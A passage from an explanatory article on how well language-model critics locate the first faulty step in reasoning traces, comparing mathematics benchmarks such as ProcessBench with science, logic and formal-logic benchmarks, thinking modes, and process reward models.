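# Finding faulty reasoning steps outside mathematics: do the gains of reasoning models carry over?

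## The first-error task and the gains on mathematics

A large language model usually answers a hard question by first writing out a sequence of steps, called a reasoning trace. Error localization means identifying which step of a trace is wrong, which is different from judging whether the answer is wrong or repairing the mistake. Developers use it to give a model feedback on single steps during training and to choose among candidate solutions. It could also help people supervise systems whose work has become hard to check. Since late 2024, models that reason at length before answering have become much better at error localization on mathematics problems. It is less clear how far that improvement extends to science questions, logical derivations, computer programs and the logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions.

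Most of the measurements use the first-error task. A critic, meaning any model that judges the steps of a trace, receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps. It returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or -1 if every step is right.

Suppose a shop sells notebooks at €3 each and takes 10% off any order of more than 20. Mara buys 24 and pays with a €100 note. How much change does she get? A model writes:

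- Step 0. Mara buys more than 20 notebooks, so the discount applies.
- Step 1. At full price, 24 notebooks cost 24 × 3 = €72.
- Step 2. The discount is 10% of 72, or €7.20, so she pays 72 − 7.20 = €65.80.
- Step 3. Her change is 100 − 65.80 = €34.20.
- Step 4. The answer is €34.20.

The subtraction in step 2 should give €64.80, so the correct response is 2. A critic that returns 3 gets no credit, even though it has detected that something went wrong.

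The task stops at the earliest error because later steps can be hard to grade. Step 3's arithmetic is correct but the change it arrives at is wrong, so two careful graders could defend opposite marks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the same reason in *ProcessBench*, the benchmark that set the pattern for most later work. Once a solution has x = 2 where x should be 3, they argue, valid algebra on the wrong value is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Other researchers grade the later steps anyway. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call a step like step 3 an "accumulation error", valid in itself but built on a faulty premise. They had models work out which earlier steps each step depends on and then check it against those alone, which raised the accuracy of error identification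 by 6 to 16 percentage points. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, counted every step that rests on a mistake as wrong, as a strict competition marker would. These conventions grade step 3 differently, but all of them put the first error at step 2.

Still, the earliest error in a trace is not always clear. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) does not treat a plausible claim as false merely because its support is incomplete. Human judges also disagree more about where an error is than about whether there is one. In that paper's pilot annotations of only 18 traces, pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a trace contained an error and 0.434 on the exact step, rising to 0.643 when a difference of one step was allowed. A critic that misses by one step may therefore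 have chosen the same step as a competent human reader, but it still scores nothing.

### How a critic earns its score

Benchmarks for the task mix flawed traces with sound ones, which gives each critic two accuracies. Let E be the percentage of flawed traces for which it names exactly the right step, and C the percentage of sound traces for which it returns -1. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two:

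F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

(Statisticians use the same name for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. A critic that always returns -1 clears every sound trace but finds no errors, so C = 100, E = 0 and F1 = 0, whereas a plain average would be 50. If the critic found 10% of the errors and still cleared every sound trace, F1 would be 18.2; if it found 50%, F1 would be 66.7.

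Some real critics score close to zero. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised for programming, cleared 98.3% of the sound traces but located the error in only 0.9% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct erred the other way on the same problems, clearing 0.8% of the sound traces and locating 32.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 1.6. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, call the lenient mistake under-critical and the harsh one over-critical. The two models have almost the same F1 but would need opposite remedies, so it is worth looking up the two accuracies behind an F1 wherever researchers publish them.

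### Prompted models and trained ones

These experiments use three kinds of critic. An ordinary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, gets the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to find the earliest error. A reasoning model gets the same prompt but is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers; OpenAI's o1-mini was an early example. A process reward model (PRM) is trained specifically to score each step for correctness.

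When a PRM only produces scores, researchers have to derive the step number from them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and counts the trace as correct if no step scores that low. Zheng and colleagues instead tuned the cut-off for some PRMs on the easiest of their four problem sets. The choice of cut-off affects results modestly. When they tuned it separately for each set, one PRM's score on Olympiad problems rose from 22.9 to 27.1.

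The distinction between trained and prompted critics has since become less clear. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM that writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. The PRM also receives the later steps, because a detour that looks like a mistake may turn out to be useful.

### ProcessBench and the models of 2024

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team published ProcessBench in December 2024. Its problems come from the public test sets of GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain problems of competition or Olympiad difficulty. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some of these models start a new paragraph after every phrase and others put several deductions in one, so the team used another model to re-divide the solutions into steps of comparable size.

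Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. They hesitated so much over the hard problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded the solutions on which five annotators could not reach this majority, about 30% of the total. This left 3,400 cases, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the other datasets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarding probably removed some of the hardest cases. The benchmark therefore leans towards errors on which experts can agree.

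The team picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, 3.5% in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH still contained a wrong step. A critic therefore cannot do well on the harder sets just by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

These are F1 scores from the original paper, and all of the models are now old.

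| Critic | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary model | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | ordinary model | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ordinary model | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
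| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, automatic step labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

o1-mini outscores GPT-4o by 26 points on average, and its lead grows from 14 points on grade-school problems to about 36 on OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, o1-mini located 80.2% of the errors, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4o, and correctly recognized 95.6% of the sound traces as error-free, compared with 58.4%.

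QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, owes most of its lead to voting. Its score of 71.5 comes from a procedure in which Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times on every trace and took the majority verdict. They also published results for a single run in which the model always picks its most probable next word. In that setting QwQ averages 49.1 over the four sets, against 45.2 for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size and 58.5 for the larger one. The o1-mini figure comes from one run per trace, so the case for reasoning models at the end of 2024 rested largely on o1-mini, a proprietary model that differed from GPT-4o in more than the length of its reasoning. Cleaner comparisons became possible with models that have a thinking mode, which switches the long chain of thought on or off within the same model.

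The Qwen team's PRM, trained on human step labels, beat all the other PRMs the team tested. Math-Shepherd got its labels automatically, from how often a model continuing from a given step reached the right final answer. Later PRMs closed much of the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is far larger than the Qwen team's earlier PRM, reaches 78.3 on ProcessBench. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) sets that score beside 44.9 for the best critic in his comparison trained only on whether final answers were right.

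### Where mathematics scores stand in 2026

ProcessBench scores have not moved far beyond those of late 2024. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 84.4, from Google's Gemini-3.8-flash with long reasoning on. In the table that Zhang and colleagues published the same year, o1-mini's old score of 87.9 is still the highest, and their own best PRM scores 75.8. Prompts and sampling differ between these papers, so the 3.5-point gap between the two top scores means little. The labels may also help explain the plateau. Zheng and colleagues warn that some error locations are likely to be wrong, particularly on the Olympiad-level problems, and the first three annotators agreed unanimously on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH traces. A perfect critic might well score below 100 on such data, though nobody has measured how far below.

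Harder mathematics leaves more room for improvement. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, graded 1,860 steps. On the first-error task, GPT-5 scored 69.7 and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from the same company, scored 21.3. Reasoning models therefore keep their advantage on much harder material, though, as before, the two models also differ in other ways. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised critic, dropped from 78.3 to 37.3. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer and smaller general model that the team simply prompted, reached 50.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that specialised critics become outdated quickly, since they learn from the solutions of one generation of models and then have to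 judge those of the next.

### Three questions inside "transfer"

When researchers ask whether these abilities transfer beyond mathematics, they may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether thinking mode helps as much outside mathematics. This can be tested by running the same model with the setting on and off, in mathematics and in another subject, and comparing the two gains. For example, if a critic goes from 60 to 80 on mathematics and from 35 to 55 on chemistry, the benefit of thinking has carried over completely, even though the critic is still much worse at chemistry. A larger gain in chemistry may only reflect more room to improve, because a model that already scores 83 on mathematics without long reasoning has little left to gain there.

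Another question is whether a critic trained on mathematics works on other material. This matters most for PRMs, because their training data come mostly from mathematics. The natural comparison is with a general model that was not trained as a critic. A PRM may do better than the general model in mathematics and worse elsewhere, even if thinking mode helps prompted models equally in both.

The last question is whether the absolute score is as high. This answer matters most to someone who wants to rely on a critic in a laboratory or a software company, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A lower score in another subject may come from the subject, or from longer traces, harder problems and less certain labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 37.4 on the science and logic problems of Sun and colleagues, almost the same as its score on the Olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues. Its score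 fell by about 41 points outside mathematics, and by about as much on the Olympiad solutions, which are still mathematics.

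## Science and logic problems with long reasoning switched on and off

Researchers have been testing error localization outside mathematics since at least 2024. *MR-Ben* (2024) has 5,975 questions from physics, chemistry, logic, coding and other subjects, and asks models to locate the faulty step in an automatically generated solution. According to Pisano and Navigli's *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), the full version also requires them to explain and correct the error. OpenAI's o1 models did well, while many other leading models of the time scored far lower. This was an early hint that long reasoning helps in other subjects too, but it came from comparing different models rather than the same model with long reasoning on and off.

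*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a like-for-like comparison. It used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions to illustrated questions on science, mathematics and common sense. Thinking made almost no difference on the task of finding the first error. Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53.8 and its thinking counterpart scored 54.0, on a scale where random guessing scores 9.1. However, the inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, and the scores pool mathematics with the other subjects.

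Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running seven models with thinking off and on. They tested them on both ProcessBench and LSR-Ben, their own benchmark of science and logic problems.

### What LSR-Ben contains

LSR-Ben has 3,595 traces, about 400 in each of nine subjects. Four are sciences (physics, chemistry, biology and computer science), and their problems come from MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional fields. For example, one computer science item asks for the value of a one-line Python expression and offers ten options.

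The other five subjects are kinds of logical reasoning, each with its own source:

- Deduction uses FOLIO, whose problems a solver can settle by first-order logic with no outside knowledge.
- Induction uses MIRAGE, a synthetic set in which the solver has to infer a rule that transforms lists of numbers.
- Abduction uses CauseLogics, also synthetic. The solver gets premises, rules and an observation, and picks the deepest cause that would explain the observation.
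- Analogy uses AnaloBench. The solver picks, out of four short stories, the one most analogous to a target story.
- Mixed reasoning uses LogiQA 2.0, whose problems may call for several kinds of logic at once.

Fifteen models wrote the solutions, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-32B then split each solution again into steps of comparable size, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed as a result. The final set has 1,763 solutions with an error and 1,832 without.

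Three annotators read each trace. The science annotators had a bachelor's degree in the subject, while the logic annotators had a bachelor's degree and were recruited by a professional annotation company. All of them had to pass a test first. Each annotator marked the earliest wrong step, chose an error type and explained the error. When the three disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their answers or argue back, for up to two rounds. If all three still gave different answers, the team discarded the trace. Together with a few other exclusions, this removed about 15% of the material, half the proportion of solutions removed from ProcessBench.

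The share of traces on which all annotators agreed ranged from 72.0% in mixed reasoning to 92.1% in induction. The paper gives an overall figure of 76.4%, although its nine subject figures average about 81%. It appears to count agreement after the discussion rounds, so these numbers probably overstate how often three people working alone would choose the same step. Annotators were unanimous less often on faulty traces than on sound ones. In biology, they all agreed on 69.6% of the traces that contain an error.

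### Seven critics, with thinking off and on

The seven models are four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-v3.2, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-flash. Sun and colleagues set the reasoning effort to "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and "high" for Gemini, and allowed up to 32,768 output tokens to avoid cutting off long reasoning. They averaged three runs for the open models but ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini only once to save money.

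Even with long reasoning switched off, the prompt tells the model to review and critique the solution step by step before it gives the number of the faulty step. The comparison therefore measures what long, trained reasoning adds to an ordinary written critique.

The last column of the table gives the retained gain, which is the F1 points that thinking adds on LSR-Ben divided by those it adds on ProcessBench. A value of 1 means thinking helps as much outside mathematics as in it. Sun and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, but it follows from their scores.

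| Critic | Mathematics, off → on | Gain | Science and logic, off → on | Gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 → 73.6 | 19.5 | 29.3 → 32.5 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 → 75.7 | 16.4 | 34.5 → 39.8 | 5.3 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 → 76.0 | 16.6 | 34.4 → 42.3 | 7.9 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 76.5 | 10.6 | 36.7 → 45.4 | 8.7 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 → 80.1 | 7.4 | 50.1 → 58.9 | 8.8 | 1.19 |
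| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 79.8 → 81.0 | 1.2 | 55.4 → 56.7 | 1.3 | unstable |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 → 84.4 | 1.0 | 63.8 → 64.4 | 0.6 | unstable |

Among the Qwen3 models, the retained gain rises steadily with size, from about a sixth to about four fifths. This happens because, as the models grow, thinking adds more points outside mathematics and fewer on mathematics, where the larger models already score better without it.

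Thinking also helps more in science than in logic, which the average over nine subjects does not show. In the four sciences, it adds 10.0 points for Qwen3-4B, 7.4 for the 8B model, 11.1 for the 14B and 10.1 for the 32B, with no clear trend by size. In logic, it lowers the 4B model's score by 2.1 points and adds 3.6, 5.2 and 7.5 points for the 8B, 14B and 32B models. The small models' low average gains therefore come mostly from logic. In science alone, the gain is still about half the mathematics gain for Qwen3-4B and nearly equal to it for Qwen3-32B.

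GPT-5.5 shows no sign of losing the benefit of thinking outside mathematics. Its ratio of 1.19 is too uncertain to show that thinking helps it slightly more there, because the ratio comes from single runs. If each gain were off by one point, the ratio could lie anywhere between about 0.9 and 1.5.

The ratios for DeepSeek and Gemini, about 1.1 and 0.6, are too uncertain to be useful. If each of Gemini's two gains were off by only half a point, its ratio could be anywhere from below 0.1 to above 2. Each subject has about 200 faulty traces, so a single trace can change the accuracy on them by half a point. Long reasoning adds very little to these two strong critics in any of the tested subjects, perhaps because they already find most of the errors without it.

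The ratio also doesn't account for the room for improvement, which is larger outside mathematics. Another measure is the share of the gap to a perfect score of 100 that thinking closes. For GPT-5.5, thinking closes 27% of the gap on mathematics and 18% on LSR-Ben, compared with 31% and 14% for Qwen3-32B and 42% and 5% for Qwen3-4B. By this measure, thinking helps all three models less on LSR-Ben than on mathematics. Neither measure is obviously the right one, since label errors probably put a perfect score out of reach on both benchmarks.

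### Where thinking lowers the score

Seven models and nine subjects give 63 pairs of scores to compare. Thinking raised the score in all 28 science pairs, sometimes by less than a point. It lowered the score in 10 of the 35 logic pairs.

The largest drops were in abduction, where Qwen3-4B fell from 19.0 to 5.8, Qwen3-14B from 24.7 to 16.4, and Qwen3-8B from 19.9 to 13.9. The other weak point was analogy, where Qwen3-4B fell from 37.9 to 28.4 and Gemini and Qwen3-8B each lost between two and three points.

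Sun and colleagues discuss only the analogies. They suggest that analogy problems require only noticing superficial similarities in meaning, so long reasoning leads to "overthinking". Their scores give this explanation little support. Thinking improved analogy scores for four of the seven models, including the two larger Qwen3 models, by 2.0 to 3.8 points. Overthinking a shallow task should affect a 32B model as well as a 4B one. The analogy traces are also not easy to judge. With thinking off, Gemini located only 38.9% of their errors, its second-lowest figure in the nine subjects.

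Abduction fits the explanation even less well. The solver has to work backwards through a set of rules to find the deepest cause, and the small models lost most on these problems. The larger models did well on the same traces, and thinking helped them. GPT-5.5 rose from 54.4 to 69.7, and Qwen3-32B from 22.0 to 32.9. With thinking on, Gemini and DeepSeek both reached about 73, among their best results in any subject. A more likely explanation is that a small model loses track in a long chain of rules and that more reasoning gives it more chances to do so, though nobody has tested this directly.

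The two accuracies behind each F1 score would help show what goes wrong, but Sun and colleagues report them only for the runs without thinking. An F1 of 5.8 implies that at least one of Qwen3-4B's two accuracies was below 6%, so the model flagged errors in nearly every sound trace or located almost none of the real ones. Better calibration might fix excessive flagging, but a model that cannot follow the rules needs more ability.

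### Critics trained on mathematics

Sun and colleagues also tested 13 PRMs on LSR-Ben, all without a thinking mode, so the fairest comparison is with general models that have thinking switched off.

| Critic | Kind | Mathematics | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, mathematics | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM, mathematics | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | PRM, planning problems | 73.6 | 28.8 |
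| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, mathematics | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | PRM, several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | general, thinking off | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | general, thinking off | 65.9 | 36.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | general, thinking off | 75.2 | 49.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats Qwen3-8B by 14 points on mathematics but trails it by 8 points elsewhere. A PRM with 72 billion parameters leads Qwen3-32B by 12 points on mathematics but only slightly on science and logic. Age may explain some of this, since the Qwen PRMs build on an earlier generation of models than Qwen3. The evaluation favoured PRMs that output scores, such as Universal-PRM-7B and VersaPRM, because the team chose a separate cut-off for each subject, using 40 traces that it then left out of the test.

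Two of the PRMs had training data from outside mathematics, and both scored higher on LSR-Ben than most PRMs of similar size. VersaPRM, whose training data cover several subjects, matched Qwen3-8B outside mathematics but scored 22 points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on mathematics. The PRM that Pisano and Navigli trained on planning problems, whose steps a program can label, matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on mathematics and scored about two points higher elsewhere. Universal-PRM-7B, a mathematics model, did as well as the planning model outside mathematics, so broader training gave only a small advantage here.

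Thinking mode makes more difference than specialised training does. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B scores 75.7 on mathematics, close to the specialised models, and 39.8 on science and logic, higher than every PRM in the study, including the one nine times its size.

The PRMs mostly fail by overlooking errors. In biology, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B correctly found no error in 94.2% of the sound traces but located only 20.4% of the errors. In abduction, the figures were 83.2% of the sound traces and 4.5% of the errors. Some small general models failed the same way on ProcessBench. A PRM finding no error in a trace outside mathematics is therefore almost no evidence that the trace is sound.

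### Which errors critics miss

In a made-up trace about a patient with diabetes, one step claims that the alpha cells of the pancreas produce insulin. The next step notes that the patient has lost these cells, and the third concludes that the patient's insulin will fall. Every inference is valid, but beta cells produce insulin, so the first step is wrong. A critic can find this error only if it knows the biology, whereas it can often recompute a wrong step in a mathematics solution from what is already on the page.

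LSR-Ben's annotators sorted errors by type. Knowledge-based errors use a false fact from outside the problem, factual errors contradict something the problem states, computational errors are miscalculations, and logical errors are conclusions that do not follow. Logical errors make up 65.1% of all errors in the benchmark and more than 80% in each of the five logic subjects. Knowledge-based errors make up 12.1% overall but 43.5% in biology.

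For the four best PRMs and the four best general models, all with thinking off, Sun and colleagues counted two ways of failing on a faulty trace. In a miss, the critic accepts the step with the first error. In a false alarm, it objects to an earlier step. These are the average rates, as percentages of the faulty traces with that type of error:

| Type of error | PRMs: misses | PRMs: false alarms | General models: misses | General models: false alarms |
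|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | 67.2 | 14.1 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
| Factual | 51.2 | 21.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Computational | 54.7 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 27.9 |
| Logical | 50.5 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| All, including other types | 52.7 | 22.7 | 26.6 | 28.6 |

PRMs miss about two thirds of the knowledge-based errors and about half of the logical ones. VersaPRM, despite its broader training, missed 69.6% of the knowledge-based errors. General models miss far fewer, and on average they are weakest on computational errors, though they differ widely. Kimi-K2 missed 54.7% of the computational errors, GPT-5.5 43.2%, and DeepSeek only 18.9%. Gemini and DeepSeek, the two strongest general critics in that comparison, missed knowledge-based errors more often than any other of the four named types, at 32.9% and 30.9%.

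If missing knowledge is the obstacle, long reasoning should help less than it does with calculation, because a model can redo a sum by thinking longer but cannot learn a new fact that way. Sun and colleagues do not break down the thinking runs by error type, but their scores by subject allow a rough check. The table gives the gain from thinking in each subject, averaged over the four Qwen3 models and separately for GPT-5.5.

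| Subject | Average steps per trace | Knowledge-based share of errors | Gain, Qwen3 average | Gain, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 13.7 | 43.5% | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Computer science | 13.4 | 27.1% | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| Physics | 12.6 | 19.6% | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Chemistry | 13.4 | 13.0% | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Induction | 10.7 | 0% | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| Deduction | 21.1 | 0% | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Mixed reasoning | 8.0 | 5.5% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
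| Analogy | 16.6 | 0% | −1.5 | 2.1 |
| Abduction | 13.3 | 0% | −4.2 | 15.3 |

For the Qwen3 models, the sciences fit the expectation fairly well. Gains are smallest in biology, where knowledge-based errors are most common. In physics and chemistry, where the traces contain many calculations, gains are almost as large as in mathematics, where the same four models gain 15.8 points on average. The same is true of induction, which involves working out rules on lists of numbers. GPT-5.5 is an exception, gaining more in biology than in chemistry or computer science. It probably knows more biology than the Qwen3 models, and long reasoning may help it recall and apply that knowledge. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only four sciences and one run of GPT-5.5, and missing knowledge cannot explain the weak gains on analogy and mixed reasoning.

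*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering derivations, includes a worked example in which the researchers deliberately misstated a rule but kept all the numbers the correct rule would give. The trace passed every automatic check, and only some of the models acting as judges noticed the error. A critic that verified the derivation by recalculating it would also have missed the mistake.

### How much of the gap comes from the subject

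Even with thinking on, the best critic in the study, Gemini-3.8-flash, scores 84.4 on mathematics (ProcessBench) and 64.4 outside it (LSR-Ben). With thinking off, all seven models score 20 to 29 points lower outside mathematics. Thinking barely changes this gap for the three strongest models, but widens it from 25 to 41 points for Qwen3-4B, because that model improves much more on mathematics.

Several other differences between the two benchmarks could account for part of these 20 points.

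LSR-Ben traces average 13.7 steps, against 7.1 on ProcessBench, and the deduction traces average 21.1. A critic scores on a trace only if it doesn't object to a sound step. If it wrongly objected to 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, it would accept 87% of sound traces with 7 steps, 75% of those with 14 and 65% of those with 21, even though its accuracy on each step was the same.

Across the nine subjects, Gemini's scores with thinking on fall as the traces get longer (the correlation is about −0.74). The correlation shrinks to about −0.57 without deduction, which has by far the longest traces and the lowest score. Some subjects don't fit the pattern. Mixed-reasoning traces average 8.0 steps, close to the ProcessBench figure, yet Gemini scores only 67.7 on them. On analogies, with thinking off, it correctly accepted 95.1% of the sound traces even though these average 17 steps,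 and its low score came from errors it failed to locate. Length probably explains part of the gap, but a controlled test would need traces of equal length from both kinds of subject.

An earlier benchmark found the opposite ordering of subjects. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,236 long traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Critics had to find every faulty section and were scored by F1 over sections. All 17 prompted models and all six PRMs scored higher on physics, chemistry and biology than on mathematics. GPT-4o, for example, scored 39.3 on the sciences and 28.6 on mathematics. The science set has only 154 traces and the scoring differs from the first-error task, so the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. But the result does show that science traces are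 not always harder to check than mathematical ones. Much depends on how hard the mathematics problems are, and some of those in this benchmark came from the AIME, a demanding American competition.

In the same study, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 27.0 overall, well below the ordinary GPT-4o-mini at 37.8. All of these models are now old, and the critics were reading the long, often repetitive output of other reasoning models, where 27% of the reasoning was redundant on average. The prompted critics got worse as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000, while the PRMs, which judge one section at a time, stayed steady at a lower level. He and colleagues also found that models judge their own traces worse than other models' traces. This matters little for LSR-Ben, where Qwen3-4B, for instance, wrote only 260 traces, about 7% of the total.

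Some objections that Sun and colleagues count as false alarms may point to real errors that the annotators missed. GPT-5.5 objected to a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of the faulty traces. If some of those objections were right, its true score would be higher and the gap smaller. ProcessBench has the same weakness, but its doctoral-level annotators could consult reference solutions. LSR-Ben's annotators had bachelor's degrees and spent about ten minutes on each trace, and Sun and colleagues do not describe giving them comparable help. They also do not report asking experts to recheck the disputed steps, which would be the obvious way to find out whether the model or the annotators were right.

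Better-qualified readers are hard to find in large numbers. For the physics traces in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, physicists with expertise in the relevant subject supplied usable labels for 174 of 237 traces. They returned 204 complete annotations covering 198 traces, including some on questions that the study later dropped, so almost every annotated trace had only one reader. LSR-Ben has three readers per trace, but they are less specialised. Labelling rules can also differ. The physics study counts a false claim as an error even if the model makes it while exploring an approach it later abandons. Under a more forgiving rule, the first error in such a trace would come later, and a critic that chose the abandoned claim would be marked wrong.

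MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, and many of them test a single fact or formula. Checking a model's derivation in a research project is different, because the relevant facts may be recent or disputed and there may be no reference answer to settle a disagreement over a step. LSR-Ben provides no evidence about that setting. Even on textbook questions, the PRMs on average, and Gemini and DeepSeek among the general models, miss knowledge-based errors more often than factual, computational or logical ones. Their scores on research material could well be lower, though the physics and chemistry results suggest that thinking would still help general models with the calculations.

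## Formal logic, where a program can check each step

In formal logic, a program can label a step without knowing any facts about the world, whereas labeling a step in a biology solution requires knowing whether it is true. A logical step is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation in which its premises are true. The program therefore looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and labels the step valid if none exists. This requires no human judge and, unlike Math-Shepherd's automatic labeling, no known final answer.

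Suppose an electrician's trace uses four statements: G (the generator is running), M (mains power is off), R (the relay has tripped) and E (an engineer must reset the relay). The premises are "if G then M", "if R then M", "if R then E", and G. A model writes:

- Step 0. The generator is running, so mains power is off.
- Step 1. A tripped relay cuts the mains, and mains power is off, so the relay has tripped.
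- Step 2. The relay has tripped, so an engineer must reset it.

The program takes the premises a step uses, adds the negation of its conclusion, and checks whether all of these statements can be true at once. It rewrites "if R then M" as the equivalent "not R, or M".

| Step | What the program tests | Can it all be true? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not G or M) and G and not M | No | valid |
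| 1 | (not R or M) and M and not R | Yes, if M is true and R is false | invalid |
| 2 | (not R or E) and R and not E | No | valid |

Step 1 fails because mains power can be off for some other reason, and the program outputs the counterexample. The correct answer to the first-error task is therefore 1.

Researchers still have to decide which premises a step may use. Step 2, that an engineer must reset the relay, is valid if it can build on step 1, but it does not follow from the original four premises alone. A program can always check steps made of simple true-or-false statements like these. No program can settle every question in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", so researchers choose problems their tools can handle.

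### Logic problems marked by people

In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues published BIG-Bench-Mistake, an early benchmark for finding errors outside ordinary mathematics problems. It relies on human annotators instead of a checker. It covers a range of logical tasks, and each reasoning trace has at most one wrong step. Some tasks are close to mathematics. In one trace, a model evaluating a long bracketed expression works out 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. Tyen and colleagues found that the language models of the time could not reliably locate reasoning errors but could correct them once told where they were.

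Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, ran four open reasoning models on BIG-Bench-Mistake and ProcessBench. Three of them are smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. These are the F1 scores:

| Critic | ProcessBench | BIG-Bench-Mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 55.1 | 25 |
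| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.2 | 25.8 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.1 | 50.7 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.3 | 53.3 | 24 |

All four do much worse on the logical tasks. Since all four were reasoning at length, the scores show the gap between the two benchmarks but not how much thinking helps on each. Scores also depend on the setup. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B scored 73.6 on ProcessBench in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, almost 7 points lower than here. Phan and colleagues also had to tell models in the BIG-Bench-Mistake prompt not to solve the problem, because strong reasoning models often worked out the answer themselves and never said which step was wrong.

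The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a reasoning model can detect an error without mentioning it. They planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the models' own reasoning on grade-school problems. The three DeepSeek models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though their visible reasoning never fixed the error. The researchers then compared the models' activations while writing these answers with their activations in runs without planted errors. The average difference was a "critique vector" that they could add to or subtract from a model's activations.

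Adding the critique vector raised F1 for all four models on both benchmarks, by about 2 points on ProcessBench and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on BIG-Bench-Mistake. Subtracting it lowered every score. A signal taken from simple arithmetic mistakes therefore carries over to logical tasks, though only by a few points, and some of those tasks also involve arithmetic. As a control, the team used the model's representation of the word "wrong", which had no consistent effect but in one case changed F1 by 7.5 points, as much as the critique vector's largest gain. The best evidence for the critique vector is that its effect was in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons.

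### Three ways to make labels by machine

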